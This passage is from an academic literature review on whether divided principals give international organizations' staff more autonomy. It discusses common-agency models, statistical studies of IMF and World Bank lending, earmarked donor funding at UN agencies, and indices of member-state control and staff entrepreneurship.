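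Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, find that principals who don't coordinate can monitor more than principals who do, even when they choose their monitoring separately. In their model, two regulators can both set cost targets for a firm and monitor it for self-dealing, such as buying supplies from the manager's own company at inflated prices. Monitoring makes self-dealing less attractive, so it becomes cheaper to get the firm to cut costs, which each regulator counts as a further benefit of monitoring. One regulator's monitoring also makes the other's more useful, whereas in Khalil and colleagues' model the principals' monitoring is partly duplicated.

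But the regulators who monitor more also set easier cost targets, and the firm always puts less effort into cutting costs than it would under fully coordinated regulators. An agency can therefore be inspected often and still face little pressure to perform, so anyone who measures control by counting audits could mistake weak control for strong control.

### A group that votes on its offer

In the models so far, each principal makes its own deal with the agent. *Collective Screening* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) studies a collective principal whose members vote on a single offer. Only the agent knows how much it would cost to accept. The members can make a generous offer that the agent is sure to accept, or a less generous one that it will accept only if its cost is low. The less generous offer risks ending in no agreement, but it lets the members screen the agent, which means learning something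 about its cost from its answer.

Suppose the agent's cost is either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and the agent accepts any offer that covers it. A member that values an agreement at 12 gains 6 from an offer of 6 and an average of 5 from an offer of 2, so it prefers to offer 6. A member that values an agreement at 8 gains 2 from an offer of 6 and an average of 3 from an offer of 2, so it prefers to offer 2. If they knew the agent's cost, both would want to offer exactly that amount.

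Members' valuations change over time, and nobody knows who will be in the majority at the next vote. In the example, a member loses 1 when it is outvoted, whichever side it is on. Learning the agent's cost today removes that risk. A lone principal doesn't face the risk, so it has one less reason to screen. Anesi and Buisseret prove that a member of a group is more willing to screen than it would be if it could decide alone, under every voting rule they consider. Division among the principals therefore makes them bargain harder with the agent, which is the opposite of what the central claim would lead us to expect.

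However, the group may not stay divided. Suppose two of five members badly want an agreement now, two want to gamble, and the fifth is leaning towards gambling because it fears being outvoted later. The two eager members can offer the fifth sole control over all future decisions. This removes its fear, so it supports the generous offer, and the three form a majority. In the full model, members can change their procedures before every negotiation, and power eventually ends up with a single member. That member may hold it informally, for example by having a veto and always making the first proposal.

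This part of the argument seems less likely to apply to international organizations. It requires members who care a lot about the present and can use the existing voting rules to rewrite them, but many organizations fix their voting rules in a treaty. A high threshold for changing the rules wouldn't always prevent one member from gaining control, though, because in the model the others may agree to this even under a unanimity rule if they are desperate enough for a deal.

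Anesi and Buisseret also assume that learning the agent's cost unites the members, though they note that it could divide them instead. If the agent's high cost were 10, the member that values an agreement at 8 would not want a deal with a high-cost agent, while the member that values it at 12 still would. Their result still holds if such cases are rare enough.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in whether a principal can benefit from information without paying for it. Gailmard's committees can do so because both receive the audit results but only the buyer pays, and so can investors who monitor separately. When two investors share a monitor, each must pay half, but each can ask for more monitoring at half price. A group that votes on its offer obtains information by risking the agent's refusal, and all the members share that risk.

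The two models also differ in what the principals are trying to learn. Gailmard's audits reveal how much of the agency's bill was avoidable, while Anesi and Buisseret's principals want to know the lowest offer the agent will accept. A board could bargain hard over an agency's budget and then do little to monitor how the agency spends it, so the results on screening and audits could both be true of the same organization.

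A UN agency that answers to both a board and separate donors probably combines several of these situations. If donors commission their own evaluations and share the findings, free-riding is more likely. If they pay fixed shares of a joint evaluation office but negotiate their grants separately, too much monitoring is more likely. To avoid both problems, donors would have to negotiate together as well as monitor together, and those who earmark their money have chosen not to.

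Economists still have no general way to predict what several principals will offer an agent. They have long known that they can treat each principal as offering a menu from which the agent chooses, but not which menus to expect, because each principal's best menu depends on the others'. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, breaks the problem up by taking the other principals' menus as given, working out how they affect what the agent wants from the remaining principal, and solving that principal's problem as if it were the only one. After doing this for each principal, Feng checks that the solutions fit together. They may not if the agent is indifferent between two combinations, because one principal may need it to choose the first and another the second.

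One of Feng's results describes a division of labour between two principals. The agent wants their contributions to add up to a target that only the agent knows. One principal offers a few fixed options, such as 0 or 5, and the other lets the agent choose freely from a range. An agent with a target of 7 takes 5 from the first and 2 from the second. Feng compares this to a federal regulator that sets a few broad regimes and lets state authorities make adjustments within them.

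The agent's freedom in this case is discretion that the principals grant because the flexible principal's wishes are close enough to the agent's and the other principal wants the same thing across broad ranges of circumstances. A researcher who saw only the outcome might conclude that the agent was playing its two principals off against each other.

Feng's method works best when each principal cares only about its own dealings with the agent. But rival governments usually also care about what an organization does for the others. For that case, Feng has to restrict how the agent would respond to offers that nobody makes in equilibrium, and rational behaviour alone doesn't guarantee those responses.

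## Statistical studies of the IMF and the development banks

The voting and incentive models give reasons to expect that disagreement among overseers gives an agent more autonomy, but also reasons to expect the opposite. The IMF offers useful evidence because its board has decided on hundreds of loans, and the governments represented on the board care far more about some borrowers than others. In *Master or Servant?*, Copelovitch (2008) asked whether disagreement among the IMF's largest shareholders helps explain why its loans vary so much.

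Copelovitch collected data on 197 short-term IMF loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. The largest, to Brazil in 2002, was over 3,000 times the size of the smallest, to Belize. The size of the borrower accounts for only part of this variation. The Fund judges a loan against the borrower's quota, and Argentina's ten loans alone ranged from 47 to 527 percent of its quota.

A loan begins with the Fund's staff, who negotiate with the borrower and send a proposal to the Executive Board. The Board can approve only loans that the staff have proposed, and it almost never amends or rejects a proposal. Formally it needs a simple majority, but in practice it decides by consensus. Copelovitch treats the five largest shareholders, the G-5 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France), as a collective principal that controls the Board. They held about 39 percent of the votes,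 short of a majority, so the voting rules alone don't justify his assumption.

### What disagreement could do to a loan

Disagreement might cause conflict on the Board. Before the 1995 rescue of Mexico, the United States wanted a large loan, while European governments with weaker ties to Mexico worried about moral hazard, meaning that a rescue would encourage reckless lending and borrowing later. Governments in the Europeans' position can demand a smaller loan or more conditions as the price of their consent. (Conditions are the policy changes, such as cutting a deficit or selling a state company, that a borrower promises in return for the money.)

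The shareholders might instead trade votes, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose the United States gains 6 from a generous loan to Mexico, while Japan loses 2 because the loan puts shared money at risk. For a generous loan to Thailand, the gains and losses are reversed. If the two governments support each other's loans, each gains a net 4, compared with nothing if both loans are blocked. The Fund then lends more than it would without the trade, even though the two governments disagree about both loans.

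The last possibility matters most for the central claim. If the shareholders are divided, the staff may be able to propose what they like. The resulting loans are hard to predict because they depend on what the staff want. The staff might follow economic criteria more closely, or try to increase their own influence with bigger loans and more conditions.

| Effect of disagreement | Loans | Conditions |
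|---|---|---|
| Conflict on the Board | Smaller | More |
| Vote trading | Larger | Fewer |
| Staff autonomy | Depends on what the staff want | Depends on what the staff want |

Copelovitch expected the outcome to depend on how much the five governments cared about a borrower. They would fight or trade favors over a borrower they cared a lot about, but when they cared little, their differences would leave the staff room to act on its own.

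### What happened to the loans

Copelovitch measured the governments' interests in two ways. The financial measure was how much each country's banks had lent to the borrower. He used the five countries' total lending to measure intensity, and the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean to measure heterogeneity. The heterogeneity score is zero if banks in each country have lent $10 billion. It is about 224, the highest possible, if one country's banks have lent $50 billion and the others' nothing. The average in the data was 116, so the five usually had quite different amounts at stake.

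The political measure was how closely each of the five's votes in the UN General Assembly matched the borrower's. Average similarity stood for intensity, and differences among the five stood for heterogeneity. The analysis also accounted for the borrower's debts, growth and political institutions, and for how likely it was to enter an IMF program.

Loans were smaller when bank lending was uneven across the five and larger when political affinity was uneven, as one would expect from conflict on the Board and vote trading, respectively. Each effect appeared only where the five together had strong ties to the borrower. Unevenness in bank lending mattered only when total bank lending was at or above its median, and political affinity followed a similar pattern.

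The results for conditions were weaker. Disagreement had no significant effect on the total number of conditions or on the number of prior actions, which are steps a country must take before it gets any money. So neither conflict nor vote trading had all the effects in the table. Disagreement was associated with fewer conditions of two kinds. Uneven bank lending was associated with fewer performance criteria, the binding targets a borrower must meet to keep receiving money, but only where total bank lending was low. Uneven political affinity was associated with fewer of the softer benchmarks and targets, but only where average affinity was low.

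Copelovitch attributes these two exceptions to vote trading. This explanation doesn't fit well with the theory, which predicts that shareholders will leave such borrowers to the staff. It also isn't clear why governments would use up favours on countries that matter little to them.

### Did the staff gain anything?

When the five shareholders had strong interests in a borrowing country, divisions among them changed the loans through their dealings with one another. Their disagreement had no significant effect on the size of loans to countries in which they had little at stake, and Copelovitch infers "by extension" that the staff had more autonomy over those loans. Other researchers cite this line of work as evidence that an agent's freedom depends on divisions among its principals, but the case for staff autonomy rests only on the loans in which the shareholders had little at stake.

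That is a large inference, because he did not measure what the staff wanted or compare their first proposals with what the Board approved. If disagreement itself freed the staff, we might also expect loans to these countries to change as disagreement grew, but he detected no such change. A simpler reading is that the staff were free because nobody on the Board cared much, and that they would have been just as free if the five had agreed.

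Staff freedom might not show up in the size of the average loan, because staff who followed economic criteria would want larger loans for some countries and smaller loans for others. One could test this by checking whether loans track a borrower's economic condition more closely when the shareholders are divided. Copelovitch found that debt, growth and other economic factors influenced the loans, which is consistent with staff having real influence. But he estimated the effects of these factors across all the loans together, so his result doesn't show when staff had more influence.

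The results on loan size also do not suggest that the staff seek to expand the Fund. Some economists predict that the staff will lend more when the Fund has money to spare, and will speed up lending while members are reviewing the quotas, to make the case for a bigger budget. Copelovitch found smaller loans in quota-review years and, in some models, when the Fund had more to lend. Quota reviews were associated with a higher total number of conditions, however, so the evidence against an expansionist staff is mixed.

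*Global finance and the politics of IMF lending* (Copelovitch, 2010) keeps the same basic account, in which the largest shareholders and the staff jointly determine loans. It mainly adds an explanation of where their preferences come from. Changes in who lends privately to developing countries, and in what form, alter what both the shareholders and the staff want from a loan. This makes the disagreements easier to understand, but it doesn't provide the missing measure of staff autonomy.

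The political half of the 2008 study also has a measurement problem, which Copelovitch later helped to expose. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, point out that voting with a country at the UN is different from being important to it. Egypt and Pakistan matter a great deal to the United States, but their UN votes are a poor guide to the loans they get. Copelovitch and Powers are criticizing research on American influence, but their point applies equally to using average voting similarity to measure how much the five governments care about a borrower. The five also had very similar voting ties to borrowers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.94, so "uneven affinity" often means a fairly small difference. I would therefore put more weight on the finding about bank lending, which points to conflict.

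In one of their examples of such conflict, Mexico asked in 1989 for an immediate 40 percent increase in an existing IMF loan so that it could pay interest to commercial banks. The United States strongly supported the request, but Britain and Germany opposed it, and the Fund postponed the increase. Mexico received less money because of the disagreement, and there is no sign that the Fund's staff gained autonomy.

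### Trading favours

Breen (2010), in *Domestic Interests, International Bargaining, and IMF Lending*, makes the fullest case for vote trading. In this account, banks and exporters who stand to lose from a foreign crisis press their own government to support an IMF loan to the country in crisis, since some of the money will come back to them. That government then wins the support of the rest of the G-5 by promising to back loans they want in the future.

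The Board is a promising setting for such bargains. It has only 24 directors, and each of the five governments appoints its own director, so none risks losing its seat before the others return its favors. None knows where the next crisis will be, so each has a reason to keep the arrangement going. And because borrowers nearly always repay the Fund, supporting someone else's loan costs little.

Breen tested the idea on 159 countries from 1983 to 2006, a period with 535 IMF programs. For each borrower and year, he identified the G-5 country with the most at stake, measured by the share of its banks' foreign lending or of its exports that went to the borrower. The more that country had at stake, the more likely the Fund was to approve a program and the larger the loan was. The effect did not differ significantly among the five countries. If the United States ran the Fund, one would expect American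 exposure to matter more.

Breen's index looks only at the most exposed country, so it is equally high whether banks in all five countries have lent a borrower the same large share of their foreign loans or banks in only one have. In the first case, all five governments want the rescue and don't need to trade anything for it. In the second, the exposed country's government needs a favour from the others. A larger loan in both cases would fit Breen's theory, but it would also fit a much simpler one in which the Fund lends more when its big shareholders have more to lose.

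Breen's and Copelovitch's results on bank lending are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. Breen examines what happens when the most exposed country has more at stake, while Copelovitch examines what happens when the stakes are less evenly spread, controlling for the total. If American banks lend more to Mexico and nothing else changes, both the total and the unevenness may rise, and the two could have opposite effects on the IMF loan. The samples also differ. Breen included cheap long-term loans to poor countries, which Copelovitch left out, arguing that mixing the two kinds of loan would bias the results.

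According to Copelovitch, Board minutes on Mexico and Korea provide some direct evidence of trading in the 1980s and 1990s, though it is hard to document because the Board so rarely votes.

Vote trading matters for the central claim because it can increase an organization's activity without giving its staff any freedom. If divided governments trade votes for each other's preferred loans, the IMF will lend more, and someone who looked only at the divisions and the growth in lending might mistakenly conclude that the staff had exploited the disagreements among shareholders.

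### When the United States steps in

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) instead attributes the staff's freedom to agreement among the major shareholders. They share principles for the Fund's work, such as stable public finances and open markets, and choose staff who hold the same principles, so they can leave the staff alone most of the time. But they disagree about when to make an exception for a particular country. When the United States badly wants one, it takes temporary control. The other members accept this because a Fund that is useful to the United States is worth more to them than one the United States ignores.

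This directly challenges the idea that disagreement creates autonomy, which Stone attributes to a 2006 chapter on the IMF by the political scientist Lisa Martin. Stone points to the World Trade Organization, whose members have deep and lasting conflicts of interest. They have let it rule on disputes about existing rules but not make new ones. Members of the European Union have likewise delegated much less in foreign policy, where they differ sharply, than in areas where their interests are close. These comparisons support the view that governments that disagree with one another delegate less in the first place. Stone's statistical analysis does not test that view, because it examines whether the United States intervenes and includes no measure of disagreement among the shareholders.

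Stone argues that the United States can take control with about 17 percent of the votes because it knows more than the other members and takes part more. Staff negotiators don't show the Board's directors their confidential briefs, which set the limits on what they can agree with a borrower. This secrecy gives the staff some autonomy from most governments, but it also gives the United States an advantage over the other members, because it has other ways to learn about the negotiations. The American director routinely interviews the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travel, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea.

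Stone used records of IMF programs in 96 countries from 1992 to 2002. He counted how many of 19 policy areas the programs' conditions covered, from government borrowing to privatization, rather than counting individual conditions. He used American foreign aid as a sign that a country mattered to the United States.

Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have a program approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect. Among capable governments that were highly vulnerable to a financial shock, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) was associated with a program that covered about a third fewer policy areas. There was no such reduction for countries that weren't vulnerable, and for the few of these with weak administrations, American aid was associated with programs about 20 percent broader. Stone's explanation is that governments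 save their influence in Washington for when they need it.

This pattern is harder to attribute to some unmeasured trait of America's friends than a simple link between aid and lenient terms would be. The trait would have to lead to easier programs mainly when those countries were in financial trouble.

Stone also looked for signs that the staff used their freedom to expand the Fund's role, and found few. The countries most eager to borrow got programs with fewer kinds of conditions, whereas staff who wanted as many conditions as possible would have demanded the most from the countries most desperate for money. Vulnerable countries that received no American aid, and so had no obvious protector, did not get broader programs than other countries without American aid.

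Yet the Fund's role had grown a great deal. In the 1970s only 26 percent of the money it lent came with substantial conditions, and by the end of the 1980s 66 percent did. In the 1990s the conditions spread into parts of domestic policy outside the Fund's traditional expertise. Stone connects this growth to the Latin American debt crisis, lending to Africa, the collapse of communism and the Asian financial crisis. The United States had also pressed for conditions originally, over the objections of the other members. These explanations don't depend on a deadlocked board. But a study of which borrowers get broader programs can't establish why programs became broader for nearly everyone, so the staff's part in the long expansion remains an open question.

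Copelovitch and Powers doubt that the United States has as much control over the IMF as Stone thinks. It can veto changes to the IMF's founding articles, but it cannot force through or block a loan alone. They compared borrowers' closeness to the United States with their closeness to the G-5 as a group, and the group measure often explained the IMF's decisions just as well. When they measured closeness by the treaties countries had joined, the usual result reversed. Countries further from the United States were about 6 percentage points more likely to start a program, and their loans were about 60 percent larger.

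Their results on conditions support Stone more. On most of their measures, countries further from the United States got more conditions. But most of these measures gave a similar result for distance from the G-5, so we can't tell from the extra conditions whether one government or five was responsible. They also didn't test Stone's more specific claim, that American influence appears when a favoured borrower is vulnerable, so their results don't undermine his evidence for it.

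They also looked at cases where the United States and the other four differed in how close they were to a borrower. In one analysis, where the United States was further from the borrower than the others were, greater distance from the United States went with a smaller loan. They found no similar evidence that the United States could enlarge loans to its friends against the others' wishes. The result depends on the measure of closeness, and they don't regard it as general, but it resembles the Mexican case of 1989. On a board that works by consensus, a large member may find it easier to shrink a loan it opposes than to expand one it favors.

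Stone's cases also show that vote trading has limits. France and Britain successfully intervened on behalf of former colonies in Africa, which could reflect a division of favours, but the United States rebuffed Japan when it tried to influence the Fund's programs in Indonesia and Korea. If the five exchanged favours on equal terms, as Breen's results suggest, Japan should have had more success.

### Agreement and reform at the World Bank

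In their 2003 article on environmental reform at the World Bank, Nielson and Tierney argued roughly that if division among principals frees an agent, agreement among them should bring it back under control. They sought to explain both how the Bank could drift away from what its member states wanted and how the members could later change it. To test the argument, they examined a series of institutional reforms and the Bank's lending from 1980 to 2000.

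A successful reform would show that united shareholders can restrain an organization, which is only half of the central claim. The earlier drift might have had a cause other than division. Governments that paid little attention to the environment in 1980 would have left the Bank alone even if they had agreed with each other. To show that division caused the drift, one would need evidence that some members had wanted reform earlier and that others had stopped them.

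In *World Bank Environmental Reform*, Gutner (2005) credited the article with a strong argument for using principal–agent theory to explain how international organizations behave, and agreed that most of them fall short of their mandates in ways that the major theories explain poorly. But she questioned how new the model was and criticized the methods and data. Nielson and Tierney (2005) replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, clarifying what they saw as their contribution and proposing ways to answer the research questions she had raised. Both sides thought the general approach was promising and disagreed mainly about whether this evidence was good enough. Any study of one organization during a period of reform has to separate the effect of the shareholders' agreement from that of other changes at the time, including changes in what borrowers asked for and what the staff believed.

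Four years later, the same two researchers and a colleague studied the large increase in lending by the World Bank and the regional development banks for health, education and safety nets for the poor after 1985. The most powerful member states had not become much keener on social policy between 1980 and 2000. If these states are the principals, as is usually assumed, the banks' staff appear to have expanded into social policy on their own.

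Lyne, Nielson and Tierney (2009), in *Controlling Coalitions*, reject that assumption. They analyzed more than 10,000 loans and measured the preferences of all member states, weighted by vote share. Measured this way, the principals' preferences were significantly related to the banks' lending. A coalition of members, including countries that researchers usually leave out, therefore appears to have supported the expansion.

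Researchers who look for mandate expansion by comparing an organization's conduct with the wishes of a few big governments can therefore mistake obedience to other principals for autonomy. The problem could affect Copelovitch's study too, since it ignores everyone on the IMF's board outside the G-5. Even when those five governments were divided, a majority of the board might have agreed on what it wanted. But a relationship between members' preferences and lending doesn't prove that the members directed the lending, because staff who wanted to lend for schools and clinics would also have found it easier to do so once a majority approved.

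### The number of conditions and how strict they are

Most of these studies judge how demanding a loan is by counting its conditions or the policy areas they cover. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) shows that such counts can mislead. A 2017 World Bank loan to Serbia had a single condition, but it required the government to have invited public bids for at least 20 state-owned companies. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than 60 conditions, many of them as vague as making "progress" in strengthening regulation.

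Winter and colleagues assembled 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021 and used automated text analysis to score how strict the language was. Strict conditions require specific changes that an outsider can verify, while lenient ones can be satisfied in many ways. They reproduced the familiar result that powerful member states influence the number of conditions, but found little evidence that these states influence strictness. Strictness was instead correlated with the Bank's own assessments of risk.

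This is better evidence of staff influence than Copelovitch had. He inferred the staff's influence largely from the lack of an effect of shareholder disagreement, while Winter and colleagues also found that a concern of the staff predicted the wording. The staff weren't necessarily defying anyone, though. Shareholders who want their money back would presumably also like stricter terms for riskier loans, so they may have been happy to grant some of this freedom.

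The Board's procedures give the staff considerable discretion over wording. At one meeting in 2017, the Board approved more than two dozen loans without discussion because nobody had objected. Staff who manage loans advance their careers by lending, and uncontroversial proposals are approved faster. According to Winter and colleagues, this encourages them to submit predictable conditions that follow standard procedures.

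Their explanation doesn't depend on disagreement among the shareholders, since even governments that agreed on everything might not read the conditions of two dozen loans before a meeting. It also helps explain why powerful states could influence the number of conditions but not their strictness. A government can easily see that a friendly country's loan has twelve conditions and ask for eight. To control how strict the conditions are, it would have to read them closely and know enough about the country to tell a demanding promise from an empty one.

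## Studies of UN agencies with separate donors and differing controls

The IMF's shareholders have to settle their differences on one board. Most UN agencies have a board too, but a government that loses an argument there can often fund what it wants separately, by signing an agreement with the agency's secretariat that specifies the purpose for which staff will use the money. Graham argues that earmarked funding thereby moves authority from the board to individual donors.

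### Going around the board

A trust fund is money that an organization manages for donors who have agreed on its purpose. *Lead or Follow?* (Reinsberg and Steinwand, 2025) describes how a government starts one at the World Bank. This lead donor negotiates an administrative agreement with the Bank, covering the fund's subject, the countries where it will work, and how it will make decisions and report on them. No parliament has to ratify the agreement. The Bank's staff run the programmes, but its governing bodies don't directly control the fund. Other governments can join by signing a standard contract, though they usually can't change the terms.

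If the donors to a fund make decisions together, they form a small collective principal. An agency can therefore answer to its board, several groups of donors and individual donors at the same time.

Some earmarks are much tighter than others. Donors can restrict money by topic, by place, by the part of the organization that spends it, and by programme or project (Ihl, Singh and colleagues 2025, *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*). A contribution for climate work in Asia leaves the staff plenty to decide, while a contribution for one project in India leaves them little. The alternative is core funding, which goes into the agency's general budget for use anywhere within its mandate. Between 2013 and 2022, the earmarked share of rich donors' aid to multilateral organizations rose from 32 to 49 percent. About two-thirds of that increase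 came in 2022, when earmarked contributions rose from $33 billion to $48 billion, so the share had grown more slowly before then than the two end points suggest.

Reinsberg and Steinwand accept Schneider and Tobin's (2013) point that decision-making power shifts to an aid agency when its donors want conflicting things. They see trust funds as a way for donors to get that power back, and they list Graham's later work (2023) among the studies that treat such funds as a way to manage differences between states.

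Reinsberg and Steinwand tested their account on 30 donor governments and 190 World Bank trust funds created between 1990 and 2020. A government was more likely to start a fund if it was active in the same sectors as other donors. The researchers interpret this as a government's attempt to lock in its own approach where others are competing for influence. Governments were also more likely to join a fund if its existing donors shared their priorities.

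So a large board may be badly divided while each fund beneath it has donors who agree. As work moved into these funds, staff could lose much of any freedom they had gained from a deadlocked board. The study examines what donors did, inferring their priorities from the sectors in which they spent aid, and doesn't measure that loss. Some staff may well have gained, since units that are good at raising money become more powerful within the organization.

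### Does separate money free an agency or bind it?

Suppose an agency's staff want to start a programme on internet access, but the board has refused to pay for it. If the agency has only core funding, the programme cannot go ahead. If it can accept earmarked money, the staff can ask twenty governments and need only one to agree. If each government independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one will pay is 88 percent.

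The more the donors' preferences differ, the more likely it is that one of them wants what the staff want. The agency's role can then grow even if most of its members never supported the growth. This is probably the best argument that separate donors give an agent autonomy, and it doesn't require deadlock.

Once an agency has signed an agreement with a donor, its staff can't move the money to another country when conditions change, and they have to report on it in whatever form the donor requires. They also can't easily replace one donor with another, because a government that wants flood warnings won't necessarily pay for schools. An agency might therefore have very little discretion in carrying out its agreements, even if it has a lot of choice about which ones to sign.

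It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for the growth. The staff may have thought of the internet programme and found a donor, or the donor may have thought of it and hired the agency. Only the first is agent-driven expansion. The accounts don't show who approached whom, so a researcher would have to find that out another way.

An agency can turn to other donors only if enough of them have money to spend. The OECD's 2026 report *Funding to the multilateral development system* attributes the recent fall in multilateral funding to tighter aid budgets, changes in donors' priorities and the winding down of spending on earlier crises. The fall was uneven. The 2024 decline at the World Bank and the IMF mostly followed unusually large contributions the year before, while funding for European Union institutions rose from $18.4 billion to $20.5 billion.

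Funding cuts could increase or reduce an agency's autonomy. With fewer donors to turn to, the staff may have to accept tighter restrictions from those that remain. But if donors cancel earmarked projects first, core funding, which the staff have more control over, will make up a larger share of the smaller budget. The large studies of aid projects mostly use data that end in 2020, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

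### Fewer restrictions, better projects

These studies can show how restricted money affects an agency's work. *Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examined 7,571 projects and found that earmarking made them less cost-effective and reduced their performance. It attributes this to the extra reporting, which takes up staff time and money. This supports the view that separate donors constrain an agency, at least once a project is under way.

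In *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2024) studied up to 3,590 UN Development Programme (UNDP) projects in 128 countries between 2004 and 2020. They treat core funding as a source of autonomy because the agency decides how to use it. Projects that relied more on core funding were smaller but met more of their objectives. Their regions also had higher scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

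The review by Ihl and colleagues, which covers 36 publications, likewise finds that core funding seems to produce better results for individual projects. It finds much less evidence about the effects on the multilateral system as a whole. Donors may also earmark money for especially difficult tasks, in which case part of the difference would come from the tasks and not the restrictions.

Honig explains more fully why freedom might help. Someone running a project on the spot often knows things that headquarters can't check. Honig imagines a job-skills project for young people, run jointly with a country's Ministry of Youth and Sports. A year in, the minister falls out with the prime minister, and the next minister is likely to neglect anything associated with the last one. A well-informed project manager would see this coming and start bringing career civil servants onto the steering committee.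 A manager who needs approval from abroad for every change, or who has to hit a fixed set of targets, may not bother to learn about the rift.

Targets can also distort the work, because staff who have to produce good numbers will concentrate on whatever is measured. The US Agency for International Development at one time used about 200 standard indicators to assess its projects, down from 500.

Honig tested the argument on more than 9,000 projects by aid organizations, including the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's aid department. Parliaments and executive boards constrained some of these organizations more than others, and the more constrained ones kept tighter control of their staff in the field. This control harmed results, particularly in unpredictable countries. Tight control may still improve work that is much the same everywhere. Honig also acknowledges that field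 staff with more freedom can misjudge a situation or use their position for private gain.

In this study, Honig treats autonomy as a characteristic of a whole organization that depends on how much it has to fear from its overseers. He did not test whether those overseers disagreed with one another, and division among them may not have the same effect as a relaxed board. An agency whose overseers are deadlocked may be safe from a formal reversal but still worry about a single government looking for a scandal. Its managers might then demand even more numbers from the field.

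Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, also doubts that disobedient officials are the main reason international organizations perform badly. Using what Lall describes as the first quantitative data set on their performance, he puts most of the blame on states that use the organizations to pursue narrow national interests. If Lall is right, autonomy could improve an organization's work by protecting it from its own members. But this argument is about the effects of autonomy, and leaves open whether division among the members creates it.

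### Comparing groups of donors within one agency

Reinsberg and Heinzel, in *Donor heterogeneity and the performance of International Organizations*, address that question more directly. They start from the familiar claim that divided principals lose the ability to enforce their controls, and complain that researchers have seldom said what kind of division they mean. They distinguish three kinds:

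- **Political interests.** Two donors may support opposite sides in a regional conflict.
- **Ideological outlook.** One government may want to leave more to markets than another.
- **Institutional constraints.** One donor's aid agency may have to justify every payment to its parliament, while another's has a free hand.

Differences between donors can have different effects. Donors on opposite sides of a conflict might watch a project closely for signs of favouritism, while those who fully agree on its purpose but have different accounting rules might just create a lot of paperwork for the staff.

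Reinsberg and Heinzel use results from 1,500 UNDP projects in more than 100 countries between 2010 and 2020. UNDP has one board, one mandate and one set of staff rules, but earmarking gives different projects different groups of donors. This is a big advantage over comparing organizations, because if projects with divided donors turn out differently, the cause can't be that one agency has a looser mandate than another.

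The conference abstract doesn't report which differences mattered or whether they helped or harmed the projects. The paper also isn't among the publications listed by the University of Glasgow's *Resourcing International Organisations* programme, which produced much of the recent research on earmarking. The study is a good way to test the central claim, but it doesn't yet provide evidence for it.

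A project's performance is only an indirect sign of autonomy, so the results would need careful interpretation. Projects with divided donors might do worse because the staff slacked, or because they wore themselves out trying to satisfy contradictory demands. Such projects might do better because the staff used their freedom well, or because donors with different views caught one another's mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the staff departed from what the donors had asked for.

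Donors also choose their partners. If they normally join like-minded governments, as Reinsberg and Steinwand found at the World Bank, then a project with a very mixed group of donors is probably unusual. It might be famine relief, for example, which governments of every kind want to support. A mixed group is also likely to be large, so a researcher could mistake the effect of free-riding for the effect of disagreement.

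Heinzel and Cormier, in *Funding Complexity and the Effectiveness of International Development Organizations*, suggest that earmarked funding may affect a single project differently from the organization as a whole. They expect earmarking to improve individual projects, because frequent reporting makes staff try harder. But as an organization accumulates more kinds of funding, they expect its administrative burden to grow and its bargaining position with recipient governments to weaken. They plan to test these expectations on more than 8,000 project evaluations from five development organizations. The first expectation seems to conflict with the 2023 study they co-wrote, which found that earmarking made projects perform worse.

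### Tight controls and enterprising staff

An agency's conduct also depends on what its staff are inclined to do. In *More control–less agency slack?*, Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) measured this inclination separately from member states' controls over staff and compared the two in eight organizations. They concluded that tighter control doesn't always go with more obedient staff.

An earlier version of the study, which Jankauskas included in a 2021 dissertation, explains the scoring. The control index adds up six items, each worth between 0 and 1:

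- whether the units that evaluate and oversee the organization report to member states or to its own head
- how often the governing body meets
- whether member states have a say in senior appointments
- what share of the professional staff come from the five main donor countries
- how easily the voting rules allow members to agree on a sanction
- what share of the budget comes from earmarked contributions

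The researchers drew on 131 interviews at the organizations' headquarters to measure the staff's inclinations. They asked, for example, whether officials regularly raised new problems and proposed their own solutions, built support among outside groups, or used their formal powers to defend the secretariat's interests. The measure again had six items, and a high total indicates entrepreneurial staff.

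| Organization | Control by member states (0–6) | Entrepreneurial staff (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | 4.87 | 5.5 |
| International Organization for Migration | 3.67 | 4 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 2.80 | 1 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | 2.46 | 4.5 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 2.41 | 3 |
| UN refugee agency (UNHCR) | 2.37 | 6 |
| UN Environment Programme | 2.25 | 5 |
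| NATO | 2.10 | 1.5 |

The numbers in the last column do not rise down the table, as they would if tighter control simply produced more obedient staff. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that the most controlled organizations always had the least entrepreneurial staff.

NATO's members must all agree before they can act, so its secretariat would have a good chance of getting away with exploiting their disagreements. Yet its staff mostly do what the members want. Member states have far stronger controls at the IMF, but its staff are still among the most enterprising in the group. Evidently, having the opportunity to act independently is not enough to make staff do so.

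Some of the contrasts are weaker than the labels imply. Jankauskas and colleagues treat the ILO as tightly controlled and NATO as loosely controlled, but the ILO's score is much closer to NATO's than to the IMF's. The interviews also reveal habits, which are not the same as slack, because staff who constantly propose new programmes may be doing what their principals hired them to do.

The item on earmarked money is a bigger problem. The index counts a larger earmarked share as more control because donors can threaten to withdraw the money. But if agencies can choose among donors, the same money may give them more freedom. UNHCR got about 99 percent of its revenue from voluntary contributions in 2018. Without this item, its control score would fall to about 1.4 out of 5. UNHCR, which has the most entrepreneurial staff, would then look much less controlled, as conventional theory would predict.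 The index also treats all voluntary money as earmarked, whereas Ihl and colleagues count unrestricted voluntary gifts as core funding.

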